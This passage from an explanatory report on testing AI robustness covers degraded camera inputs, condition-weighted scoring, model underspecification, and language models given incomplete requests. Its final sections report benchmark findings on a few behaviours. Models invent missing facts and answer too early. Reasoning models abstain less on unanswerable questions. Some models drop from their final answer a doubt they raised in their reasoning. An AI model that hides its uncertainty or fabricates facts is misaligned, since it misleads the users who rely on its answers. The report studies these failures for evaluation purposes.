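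When its input was noisy, the first model classified almost all crops as damaged, so it missed very few damaged crops but recognised only 11% of healthy ones. The second model has no "healthy" category, so it diagnosed all the other healthy fields with drought or weeds. Testers should therefore add image corruption where it arises in use, in this case on the phone, and score the system's final answer.

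### From a list of causes to a set of images

A buyer needs a test set that resembles the inputs its system will receive. Suppose a delivery company wants cameras in its vans that detect pedestrians near crossings. The company first has to list what can degrade the picture. It is easy to leave something out, because people tend to think of fog but overlook problems such as a camera knocked out of alignment in the car wash.

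*Situation coverage* is a systematic way to list the conditions to test. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) apply it to cameras in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. They start from an existing list of 30 causes of camera degradation, which sensor engineers, safety assessors and people who know the application narrow to the 22 that matter. These experts then give each cause a few discrete states. For example, a scratch on the lens can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. They also group causes that occur together, such as scratches and obstructions. All the feasible combinations of states within a group form a grid.

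| Group of causes | Examples | Situations in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between individual cameras | Misaligned sensor, impure lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics, degraded lens | 36 |
| Use | Scratches, dirt, a displaced camera | 108 |
| Environment | Low light, extreme temperature | 12 |
| The rest of the vehicle | Distortion by the windscreen, unstable power | 24 |

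Each row of a grid becomes part of a requirement. In one example, the system must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the vehicle is 50 m away, under all the listed conditions. This in effect sets a minimum standard for each condition.

The paper is a position paper that does not test the method, and its expert judgements are only illustrations. Its list also lacks separate rows for fog and rain, and the method excludes causes that only delay or lose frames, although a lost frame matters to a van that has to brake. Real recordings are the best check on such a list.

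The company should therefore measure how often each condition occurs and how severe it is. It could save images from its vans at random moments over a full year, and record the light in lux, the visibility range and the state of the lens for each. The moments have to be random because saving only the images that the software handles poorly would show which conditions cause it problems, but not how common those conditions are.

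These recordings also supply most of the *real test images*. The company will soon have enough images of common conditions, but other conditions may never occur in the sample. It can stage some of these, for example by fitting a scratched lens, and produce others artificially. It should *compare artificial fog with real fog* wherever it has images of both. Suppose a detector misses 12% of pedestrians in real fog with 100 m visibility, but only 5% in artificial fog that should be equally thick. The artificial fog is then too easy, and the company has to adjust it or avoid using it for a pass mark. It should repeat the comparison with several detectors. If they rank in the same order in artificial fog as in real fog, the artificial fog is still useful for choosing between them.

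*Combinations* need to be limited. The five grids contain 252 situations in total, but they combine causes only within a group, so no row has a scratched lens in low light. Combining all the groups would give 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24, or about 81 million situations. Vassilev and colleagues met the same problem with far fewer factors, and suggest random sampling or a search guided by the scenarios that proved difficult. The company can also choose situations so that every pair of states occurs together at least once, which usually takes a few dozen situations. It should add the larger combinations that are common in its own recordings, such as rain, darkness and a dirty lens.

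For every image, someone must be able to establish what was in the scene. A laser scanner on the roof of a van is a good way to do this, because it can record a pedestrian even when the camera image is nearly black. A person should then look at the camera image alone. If the person can find the pedestrian, the software should too. If not, the software should warn the driver or slow down. Labels also need an independent source. In the Kenyan crop data, an algorithm supplied the labels where no expert was available, so part of the test may measure agreement with that algorithm.

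The last step is to withhold the test images from the developer. The company should still tell the developer which conditions the test covers, because it wants the developer to prepare for fog, for example. Hendrycks and Dietterich are stricter with ImageNet-C. They discourage any training on its corruptions, because they want to measure how models handle corruptions not seen in training, and they cite work in which training on one kind of blur did not generalize to others. The company can get some of this benefit by also keeping one or two conditions secret.

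The held-back images also need to be properly separated from the training images. Hagbe and colleagues split their photographs at random and had no record of which plot each one came from, so pictures of the same plot may appear in both training and test data. The vans' images should be split by vehicle and route. If the seller fails the test and sees the test images to find out why, the company needs new ones for the next attempt.

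### Common conditions, rare conditions and reweighting

The company now has to decide how many images of each condition to include. If it follows the operational profile, the overall score estimates how the software will perform in the vans. But a condition that makes up 1% of driving then gets 1% of the images, which may be too few to reveal a serious weakness. If the company includes many images of rare, difficult conditions, it finds the weaknesses, but the overall score greatly understates daily performance.

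Suppose the company can afford 2,000 images, each with one pedestrian, and takes 500 from each of four conditions.

| Condition | Share of driving | Images if sampled by frequency | Images if sampled equally | Missed in the equal sample | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 1,600 | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Dry night | 15% | 300 | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Rain by day | 4% | 80 | 500 | 30 | 6% |
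| Rain at night | 1% | 20 | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| All | 100% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 205 | 10.3% |

The detector misses 10.3% of pedestrians in the test, but this figure describes a place where it rains half the time. To estimate performance in the vans, the company multiplies each condition's miss rate r by its share of driving w and adds the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄ = 0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.04 × 6% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.9%

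This is *reweighting*. It has the same effect as counting each clear-day image 3.2 times (80% of driving divided by 25% of the test) and each image of rain at night 0.04 times.

Equal sampling makes the overall estimate slightly less precise. Its standard error, a measure of how much chance affects the result, is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for sampling by frequency. But for rain at night, equal sampling reduces the standard error from about 10 points to 2. With the 20 rain-at-night images that sampling by frequency provides, and six misses among them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The emergency-call example below shows how many samples each condition needs.

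The company can also reuse the results when its mix of driving conditions changes, without collecting more images. If winter driving is 50% clear days, 35% dry nights, 10% rain by day and 5% rain at night, the estimate rises to 4.0%. The same calculation works for a public benchmark that reports plain error rates for each condition. It does not work directly with ImageNet-C's corruption errors, because each one is the model's error divided by AlexNet's.

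Reweighting cannot help with a condition that has no images, and it assumes that the images within each condition are typical of it. Choosing images because a model failed on them breaks this assumption. ImageNet-A, one of the test sets that Taori and colleagues used, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among more accurate models, scores rose steeply with accuracy. The company should therefore choose difficult images by their condition, such as rain at night, and keep known failures in a separate set for checking updates.

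The weighted miss rate is still an average. If the contract only limited that average to 2%, the company would buy a detector that misses three in ten pedestrians on rainy nights. The same detector would fail if the contract also limited the miss rate in each condition to 10%.

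## Why models that are equal on clean data differ on degraded data

Suppose the delivery company is choosing between two pedestrian detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians on clear days. On rainy nights, one might miss 5% and the other 30%. Models can differ like this even when a developer trained them in the same way on the same data, so the company cannot use clean test scores to choose between them.

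### Fifty copies of one network

A neural network starts training from random numbers, which a computer generates from a value called a *seed*. Nobody picks a seed for its effect on the finished model, so two networks that differ only in their seeds ought to be interchangeable.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested whether models that are equal on clean data are also equal on degraded data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 with different seeds and tested them on ordinary photographs, on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. They ran the same tests on 30 copies of BiT, a larger network. The BiT copies shared most of their training, on a much bigger collection of images, and differed only in the last stage.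 The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

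If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet-50 copies are about half a point apart on clean photographs and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. The correlation between clean scores and scores on each corruption was too weak to distinguish from zero, so choosing the copy with the highest clean score would not have helped to find one that handles corrupted photographs well. A good score on one corruption did not reliably predict a good score on another either.

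No buyer would accept any copy of a model that gets 20% of pixelated pictures right. BiT's results are more relevant in practice because it is far more accurate on damaged pictures. Even so, accuracy still varies about 20 times as much between its copies on pictures with changed contrast as on clean ones.

D'Amour and colleagues call the cause *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In one of their examples, infections in the early weeks of an epidemic grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine this rate but not β and D separately. If the rate is 0.2 a day, β could be 0.3 with D at 10 days, or 0.4 with D at 5 days. Both pairs fit the early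 data perfectly, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 15% with the second. Similarly, performance on clean photographs doesn't determine which image model training produces, because many different models do equally well on them.

The same study trained ten copies of an eye-screening model, which differed only in the random seed for the final training stage. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The test set for the new camera was small, with 287 images against 3,712, but the wider spread was still statistically significant after allowing for this (p = 0.007). A clinic with a camera type missing from the training data should therefore test the model again after any retraining, even if the seller changed only the seed.

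### Current models in visual noise

Today's vision-language models handle degraded pictures much better than ResNet-50, an old network, but their scores on clean pictures still don't predict how well. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested ten models on spatial and physical reasoning about pictures, then added increasing visual noise to the same pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

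| Model | Clean | Noise level 15 | Noise level 25 | Noise level 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 64.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 56.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.7 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2 | 39.3 | 40.1 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.4 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 40.3 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 are less than two points apart on clean pictures and almost eight points apart at the highest noise level. GPT-5.6 Luna is slightly less accurate than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on clean pictures and slightly more accurate at the highest noise level. A difference of a point or so may be chance, since Gemini's accuracy rose 1.4 points with light noise, but Claude Opus 5 lost accuracy with every increase in noise.

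These models differ in size, design and training data, so we cannot tell from the test which of these caused their results to differ. Several mechanisms could be responsible, alone or together.

### Cues that clean data cannot tell apart

A model can often reach the right answer in more than one way. A *shortcut cue* is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no reliable connection to it, such as the grass in photos of cows.

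Sometimes the shortcut improves the clean score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied heavily on ink, because doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged cancerous. A model that ignored the ink would have done worse on those photographs. In other cases, the shortcut and the proper cue work equally well on clean data, and which one the model uses depends on chance.

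Experiments with language models by D'Amour and colleagues show how much chance can matter. The researchers trained 100 copies of a model that rates how similar two sentences are. Every copy's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then measured how strongly each copy associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies.

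A model may use the grass to identify a cow even when the cow is in plain view. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that simple classifiers use such shortcuts even on easy tasks, where one would expect them to succeed without them. They trace this to two kinds of imbalance that the shortcut creates in the data, one geometric and one statistical. Roughly, if 95 of 100 cows stand on grass, a rule about grass classifies those 95 correctly, and the model can memorise the other five.

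Shortcuts also occur in audio. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested classifiers that learn to recognise a new kind of sound from one or five examples. Accuracy fell when the background sounds no longer matched, and fell further when the background suggested a different kind of sound.

Training can reduce the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two vision-language models on pictures with misleading cues. Training on more kinds of misleading cue made the models better at handling new kinds but worse on ordinary pictures. If that is common, a buyer who picks the model with the highest clean score may be picking the one that relies most on shortcuts.

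### Fragile cues vanish first

Suppose one model recognises cats by their outline and another by the texture of their fur. Both succeed on sharp photographs. Blur destroys fine detail first, so the texture disappears while the outline is still visible, and the second model fails at a much lower level of blur than the first.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews research showing that many image models rely on texture, which makes them especially sensitive to blur. It also cites a comparison of 84 versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, which found that the design of the image-processing part strongly affected how well a version handled blur. Some vision-language models shrink every picture to a fixed size, which discards fine detail before it reaches the rest of the model. Others cut the picture into tiles at several scales, which may partly compensate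 for blur.

A cue that is unreliable in blurred images may be reliable under other kinds of degradation. If a parked van hides half of the cat, the outline is incomplete but plenty of fur is still visible, so the first model, which relies on the outline, is now the one likely to fail.

### Each kind of damage removes different information

For this reason, training on one kind of damage may not help with another. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) showed this with two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount.

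Geirhos and colleagues trained networks to sort pictures into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. A network trained on one kind of distortion beat human observers on that distortion, often by a wide margin. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than guessing on uniform noise, and vice versa. They then trained networks on eight kinds of picture, leaving out one of the two noises. These networks did well on everything they had trained on, but got only 11% to 14% of pictures with the missing noise right, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

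As noise increased, people spread their wrong answers fairly evenly over the categories, while networks increasingly concentrated theirs in a few. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier paper from the same group, suggests that networks may treat noise as part of the object's texture, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the picture.

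The 2018 result is not a general law, because a more recent training method helped with four families of damage. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) trains vision-language models to repair damage to their internal representation of a picture. This improved the accuracy of two different models on all 11 benchmarks under severe noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. The gains can be small. On one set of questions about photographs, severe noise lowered the ordinary model's score by 4.5 points and the specially trained model's by 3.1.

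Current models still have different weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) lists the five corruptions that reduce each model's accuracy the most at each severity. The table shows some of these losses in percentage points.

| Corruption | Gemma3-12B | InternVL3.5-4B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted-glass blur, low severity | 8.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium severity | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
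| Zoom blur, medium severity | 8.9 | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Zoom blur, high severity | 9.9 | 11.1 | 12.3 |

Gemma's performance drops more than that of the two InternVL models under light frosted-glass blur, and less under strong zoom blur. At low severity, brightness changes are among the five most harmful corruptions for Gemma but not for either InternVL model.

All three models lost more accuracy to frosted-glass blur at low severity than at medium severity. The figures suggest a test set of about 324 questions, so Gemma's difference between the two severities is about 14 questions and may be partly due to chance. Even so, testers should not assume that a model that passes at one severity will pass at every milder one.

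### A weak link in a chain

Most products run several components in sequence. Suppose two versions of the pharmacy's form reader first locate the dose on the page and then read it. On clean forms, system A's locator is right 99% of the time and its reader 96%. In system B, these figures are reversed. Both systems therefore enter the right dose on about 95% of clean forms (0.99 × 0.96).

| Condition | System A | System B |
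|---|---|---|
| Clean forms | 95% | 95% |
| Blur, with five times as many reading errors | 0.99 × 0.80 = 79% | 0.96 × 0.95 = 91% |
| Stains, with five times as many locating errors | 0.95 × 0.96 = 91% | 0.80 × 0.99 = 79% |

The hospital with the old scanner should buy B, and a hospital where people put coffee cups on forms should buy A. A buyer can't tell which system suits them from the end-to-end score on clean forms, so they should also ask the seller for each component's error rate.

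The calculation assumes that the two components fail independently and that the reader cannot recover from a wrong location. Real chains can be worse, because a component may pass on an uncertain result without marking it as uncertain. In the Kenyan crop system, the second model could not correct the first model's false alarms.

### Conditions that the training data hardly cover

Every model has to handle the kinds of input with many training examples correctly to score well. When a kind of input has few examples, the training data do little to determine how the model handles it, so random seeds and other arbitrary choices have more influence.

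Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found that rare examples also leave a model fragile. The training pictures contained a shortcut that worked for most of them. When Kumar applied the same small disturbance to every picture after training, the model's answer changed far more often for the pictures that the shortcut did not fit. Kumar's explanation is that the model handles the common pictures with one shared rule but fits each of the others separately, and a fit to a single picture breaks easily.

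This test also offers a partial remedy, because it finds the neglected examples without anyone having to label them. Kumar used it on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Giving more weight to the pictures it found raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 57.3% to 80.8%. Training with every picture's group known reached 85.8%.

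The delivery company should therefore ask the seller how many training images showed each condition. Two detectors may both have learned from a million images, with 20,000 of rain at night in one set and 200 in the other.

### How two models at 95% come apart

The effect of random noise on accuracy can be calculated for a very simple model, a version of one in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). The model sorts pictures into two equally common classes, for example "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". It adds up the evidence in each picture to get a single score and answers "pedestrian" if the score is above zero.

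Suppose the model's score on clean pictures follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1.645 when there is a pedestrian and −1.645 when there isn't. The model is right when the score is positive for a picture with a pedestrian or negative for one without. The probability of this is Φ(1.645), or 95%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

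Noise of severity s in the picture adds a random error to the score, with a standard deviation of g × s. The *noise sensitivity* g expresses how much of the noise reaches the score. Independent errors add up as squares, so the total standard deviation is √(1 + (gs)²) and

accuracy = Φ(1.645 / √(1 + (gs)²))

| Severity s | Accuracy with g = 0.5 | Accuracy with g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
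| 0.5 | 94% | 88% |
| 1 | 93% | 77% |
| 2 | 88% | 66% |
| 4 | 77% | 58% |

At s = 0, the term with g disappears from the formula, so a clean test doesn't measure noise sensitivity. A model has a low g if it combines many pixels that support the same answer, because the noise largely averages out. A model that relies on a slight contrast between neighbouring pixels has a high g.

The formula also gives the highest severity at which a model still meets a minimum accuracy. If the buyer requires 90%, gs must not exceed about 0.80. The first model meets this up to a severity of 1.6 and the second only up to 0.4.

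The calculation assumes that the scores follow bell curves, that the noise is random and unrelated to what the picture shows, and that the model always gives an answer and always weighs the evidence the same way. Blur or a missing part of the picture would also shrink the 1.645, because it removes evidence rather than only adding error. With more than two classes, accuracy could fall well below 50%.

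Some real curves have roughly this shape. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on questions about pictures with increasing noise. It scored 61.1% at a noise level of 0.10, the same as on clean pictures. Its score then fell to 55.6% at 0.25, 51.7% at 0.50 and 41.7% at 1.00. The flat start matches the formula, in which squaring makes small errors negligible. In the example, a gs of 0.25 lowers the score by only half a percentage point. A buyer who tests only with light noise will therefore find that almost every model passes.

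In other systems, performance collapses over a small range of severity. One cause is a fixed threshold later in the chain. If a car brakes only when its confidence exceeds 0.75, a drop from 0.76 to 0.74 turns full braking into none. This may partly explain why some cars in NHTSA's tests did much worse on lower beams than in daylight. Information can also vanish all at once, for example when the strokes of a digit become thinner than a pixel. And a network that starts to label everything "bottle" gets every other category wrong at the same time. Testers should therefore use closely spaced severities near the limit of the operating envelope, instead of assuming that performance changes smoothly between two distant ones.

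### When clean accuracy does predict the rest

Miller and colleagues provide strong evidence on the other side. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on data that differed in some way. Both axes use the scale Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the function above, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.

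In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. R² measures how well the line fits, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | Different test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten categories | Newly collected pictures (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 |
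| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |

Accuracy can fall even when the fit is good. In Miller and colleagues' theory, moving to new data multiplies a model's position on the stretched scale by a constant. If the constant is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data gets 88% on the new data, and one with 98% gets 92%. The models stay in the same order, so if this held everywhere, a buyer could choose the model with the best clean score.

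This is compatible with D'Amour's experiment because Miller's models range from poor to excellent, and across such a range clean accuracy explains most of the differences. D'Amour's copies had nearly identical clean scores, so clean accuracy could explain almost none of the differences between them. The finalists in a purchase are usually more like D'Amour's copies, so a clean test works well for narrowing twenty candidates to four but poorly for choosing among those four.

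The formula also helps explain why the line fails for Gaussian noise. The points form a line if every model has the same noise sensitivity g. This happens when the noise resembles the natural variation in the pictures, because a model that picks up more of one then picks up more of the other. Ordinary Gaussian noise does not resemble that variation, so g differs from model to model. Miller and colleagues tested this idea with noise that had the same statistical structure as the CIFAR-10 pictures, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

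Medical images were a more worrying exception. Models had to detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital whose images they had not trained on. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Training on artificially varied images narrowed this range considerably but did not eliminate it.

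Later studies have looked for conditions in which the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data fails. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relationship becomes moon-shaped when the data contain shortcuts. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues reversed the slope, so that models with better scores on familiar data did worse on new data. They trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut to the right label, and they corrupted the labels with a probability of 0.5. The slope reversed only when the models had learned all the training labels, including the wrong ones. With correct labels, or when training stopped earlier, models that did better on familiar data also did better on new data. Few buyers will encounter label errors on that scale. But in a simpler simulation,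 more training data made the problem worse when some labels were wrong, so a large dataset does not necessarily prevent it.

An average over all the new data can also hide a subset on which the models that do better on familiar data do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. Across all the images from a new hospital system, accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the new data. In a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60. For example, the models that were most accurate on familiar data did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

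Because an algorithm selected those images to make the correlation negative, the result could have come from random variation. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one group of models and checked the result with another. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets and was close to zero in subsets of the most difficult images. In a collection of wildlife photographs, the selected images included partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, while those left out looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. The average over all photographs would therefore be the wrong guide for a buyer with infrared cameras.

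The line may also look more common than it is because of how researchers choose their tests. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* finds that most leading benchmarks do not change the shortcuts in a way that would hurt a model relying on them.

Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy on new data without any labels, which would save the buyer a lot of work. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail where strong shortcuts distinguish the subgroups in the data, but do much better on subgroups without strong shortcuts. A buyer who does not know which shortcuts a model uses cannot tell which case applies. For vision-language models, *Edge Reliability Gap* reports that accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated on a benchmark with 14 kinds of corruption. The buyer therefore still has to test the finalists in each condition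 that matters.

### Humanity's First Exam

Even a score on clean data can overstate how dependable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote the questions in families of four close variants and repeated each question to test whether a model that succeeds once will succeed every time.

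On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their scores averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Models within two points of each other on the usual measure were up to 12 points apart in consistency. Some decline is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row only 61% of the time.

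Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, so the scores are not typical of all easy questions. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to people. The comparison between single and repeated tries is more informative than the scores.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols, presumably because it cannot correct a detail that the model misperceived at the start.

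These pictures were not degraded, so the model is already inconsistent before a tester adds blur or noise. If the tester asks each question once with a clean picture and once with a damaged one, some answers will change by chance, and the damage will appear to have changed them. Asking each question several times in both conditions separates the effect of damage from chance.

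## Language models given incomplete or ambiguous requests

Unlike a blurred or noisy input, which had a clear answer before it was damaged, a legible written request can have no single right answer, often because it leaves out something only the user knows. When a language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receives a bad input, the best response is therefore often to ask a question.

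Suppose a company wants to buy an assistant that books travel for its staff. Requests can be unclear in at least four ways.

| Problem | Request | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | "Book me a train to Leeds." | Ask for the date and time |
| Several meanings | "Book me a flight to Birmingham on Friday." | Ask whether the employee means England or Alabama, unless the context settles it |
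| False premise | "Move my Tuesday flight to Wednesday," from someone with no flight on Tuesday | Point out that there is no such booking |
| Contradictory instructions | "Get me to Glasgow by 9 a.m. on a train that leaves London after 7." | Explain that no train is fast enough, and ask which time matters more |

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, define answerability in a way that covers all four. A question q with context c is answerable if F(c, q), the set of answers that the context supports, has exactly one member. A missing fact or a second meaning leaves more than one answer, while a false premise or a contradiction leaves none. This matters for scoring because the assistant can ask a bad question. For example, asking the employee in the third row which Wednesday flight they would prefer accepts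 the false premise.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often supply the facts one at a time. To test how well models handle this, Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions from existing tests into short pieces. In one instruction, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then reveals the other facts over several messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will calculate 3 hours (60/20), but the right answer is 5 hours (60/(20 − 8)).

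Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, in more than 200,000 conversations. The models received the instruction whole, split into pieces that were all listed in one message, or split into pieces sent one at a time. The table shows the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, on four of the six kinds of task.

| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
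|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Arithmetic | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower on average when models received the instruction one piece at a time than when they received it whole. Listing all the pieces in a single message lowered scores by only about 5%, so most of the loss came from the gradual delivery rather than the rewording.

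To find out whether the models had become less able or less reliable, Laban and Hayashi compared the ten runs of each instruction. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of the scores, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

A = P₉₀ and U = P₉₀ − P₁₀

Suppose one model scores 60 on every run, while another scores 100 on six runs and 0 on four. Both average 60, but the first has an ability of 60 and an unreliability of 0, while the second has 100 for both. When the instructions arrived in pieces, ability fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but their success varied much more between runs, which a tester can't detect by running each conversation only once.

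The models did worse mainly because they answered too early. They filled the gaps with assumptions, then relied on their first answer even after the user had supplied the real facts. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 65, still far below the 93 it reached when given the whole instructions at once. Turning the models' randomness setting down to zero did not solve the problem either.

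The simulated user in this test revealed another fact at each turn whatever the model did, so the scores are weak evidence of how much asking questions helps. A conversation also ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so models had several attempts when the instruction came in pieces but only one when it came whole, which makes the drop in scores more striking.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to hold back its answer until it had all the pieces of a split instruction raised its accuracy on such instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. A buyer should therefore treat answering too early as a weakness the seller can fix, and test for it.

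### Questions without a supported answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do when missing facts are never supplied, whereas the split instructions eventually supplied them all. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. It covers questions with missing context, unclear intentions or false premises, and questions whose answers are unknown, subjective or out of date.

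For the mathematics and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question. Jay's problem would become just "How long will it take before he has 60 snowballs?" Models often invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer, even though the gap was obvious. Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical cases. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones in the same family.

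Developers train *reasoning models* to work through a problem at length before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary versions they were made from. The reasoning versions were better at answerable questions but, in the study's most surprising result, abstained 24% less often on average when a question was unanswerable. This was true even in mathematics, the subject they had trained on most. A likely reason is that this training rewards correct final answers and never rewards declining to answer.

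The models' reasoning had often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. Gu and colleagues measured this discrepancy directly. The models they tested, both open and closed, abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. The researchers then trained two of the open models to abstain, and one of them afterwards detected the missing information in 77.8% of such questions but abstained on only 63.6%. When they instead trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, the models abstained on almost every question where they detected missing information. Testers should score only what users see, because doubt in the hidden reasoning doesn't help them.

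*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the problem with reasoning training persists, at least in open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The non-reasoning versions abstained better than they answered, while the reasoning versions did the opposite. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but kept reasoning afterward. Rewarding them for stopping at that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

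### What people leave out

Researchers made the requests in these tests unclear by deleting or splitting text. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) instead observed what real people leave out, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten medical cases, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each. The Oxford researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine they were the patient, name the relevant conditions and choose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Three groups could each consult one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

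| | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models alone, given the complete case | 94.9% |
| Mentioned by the model in its conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Named by participants who had used a model | Less than 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants using the models. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

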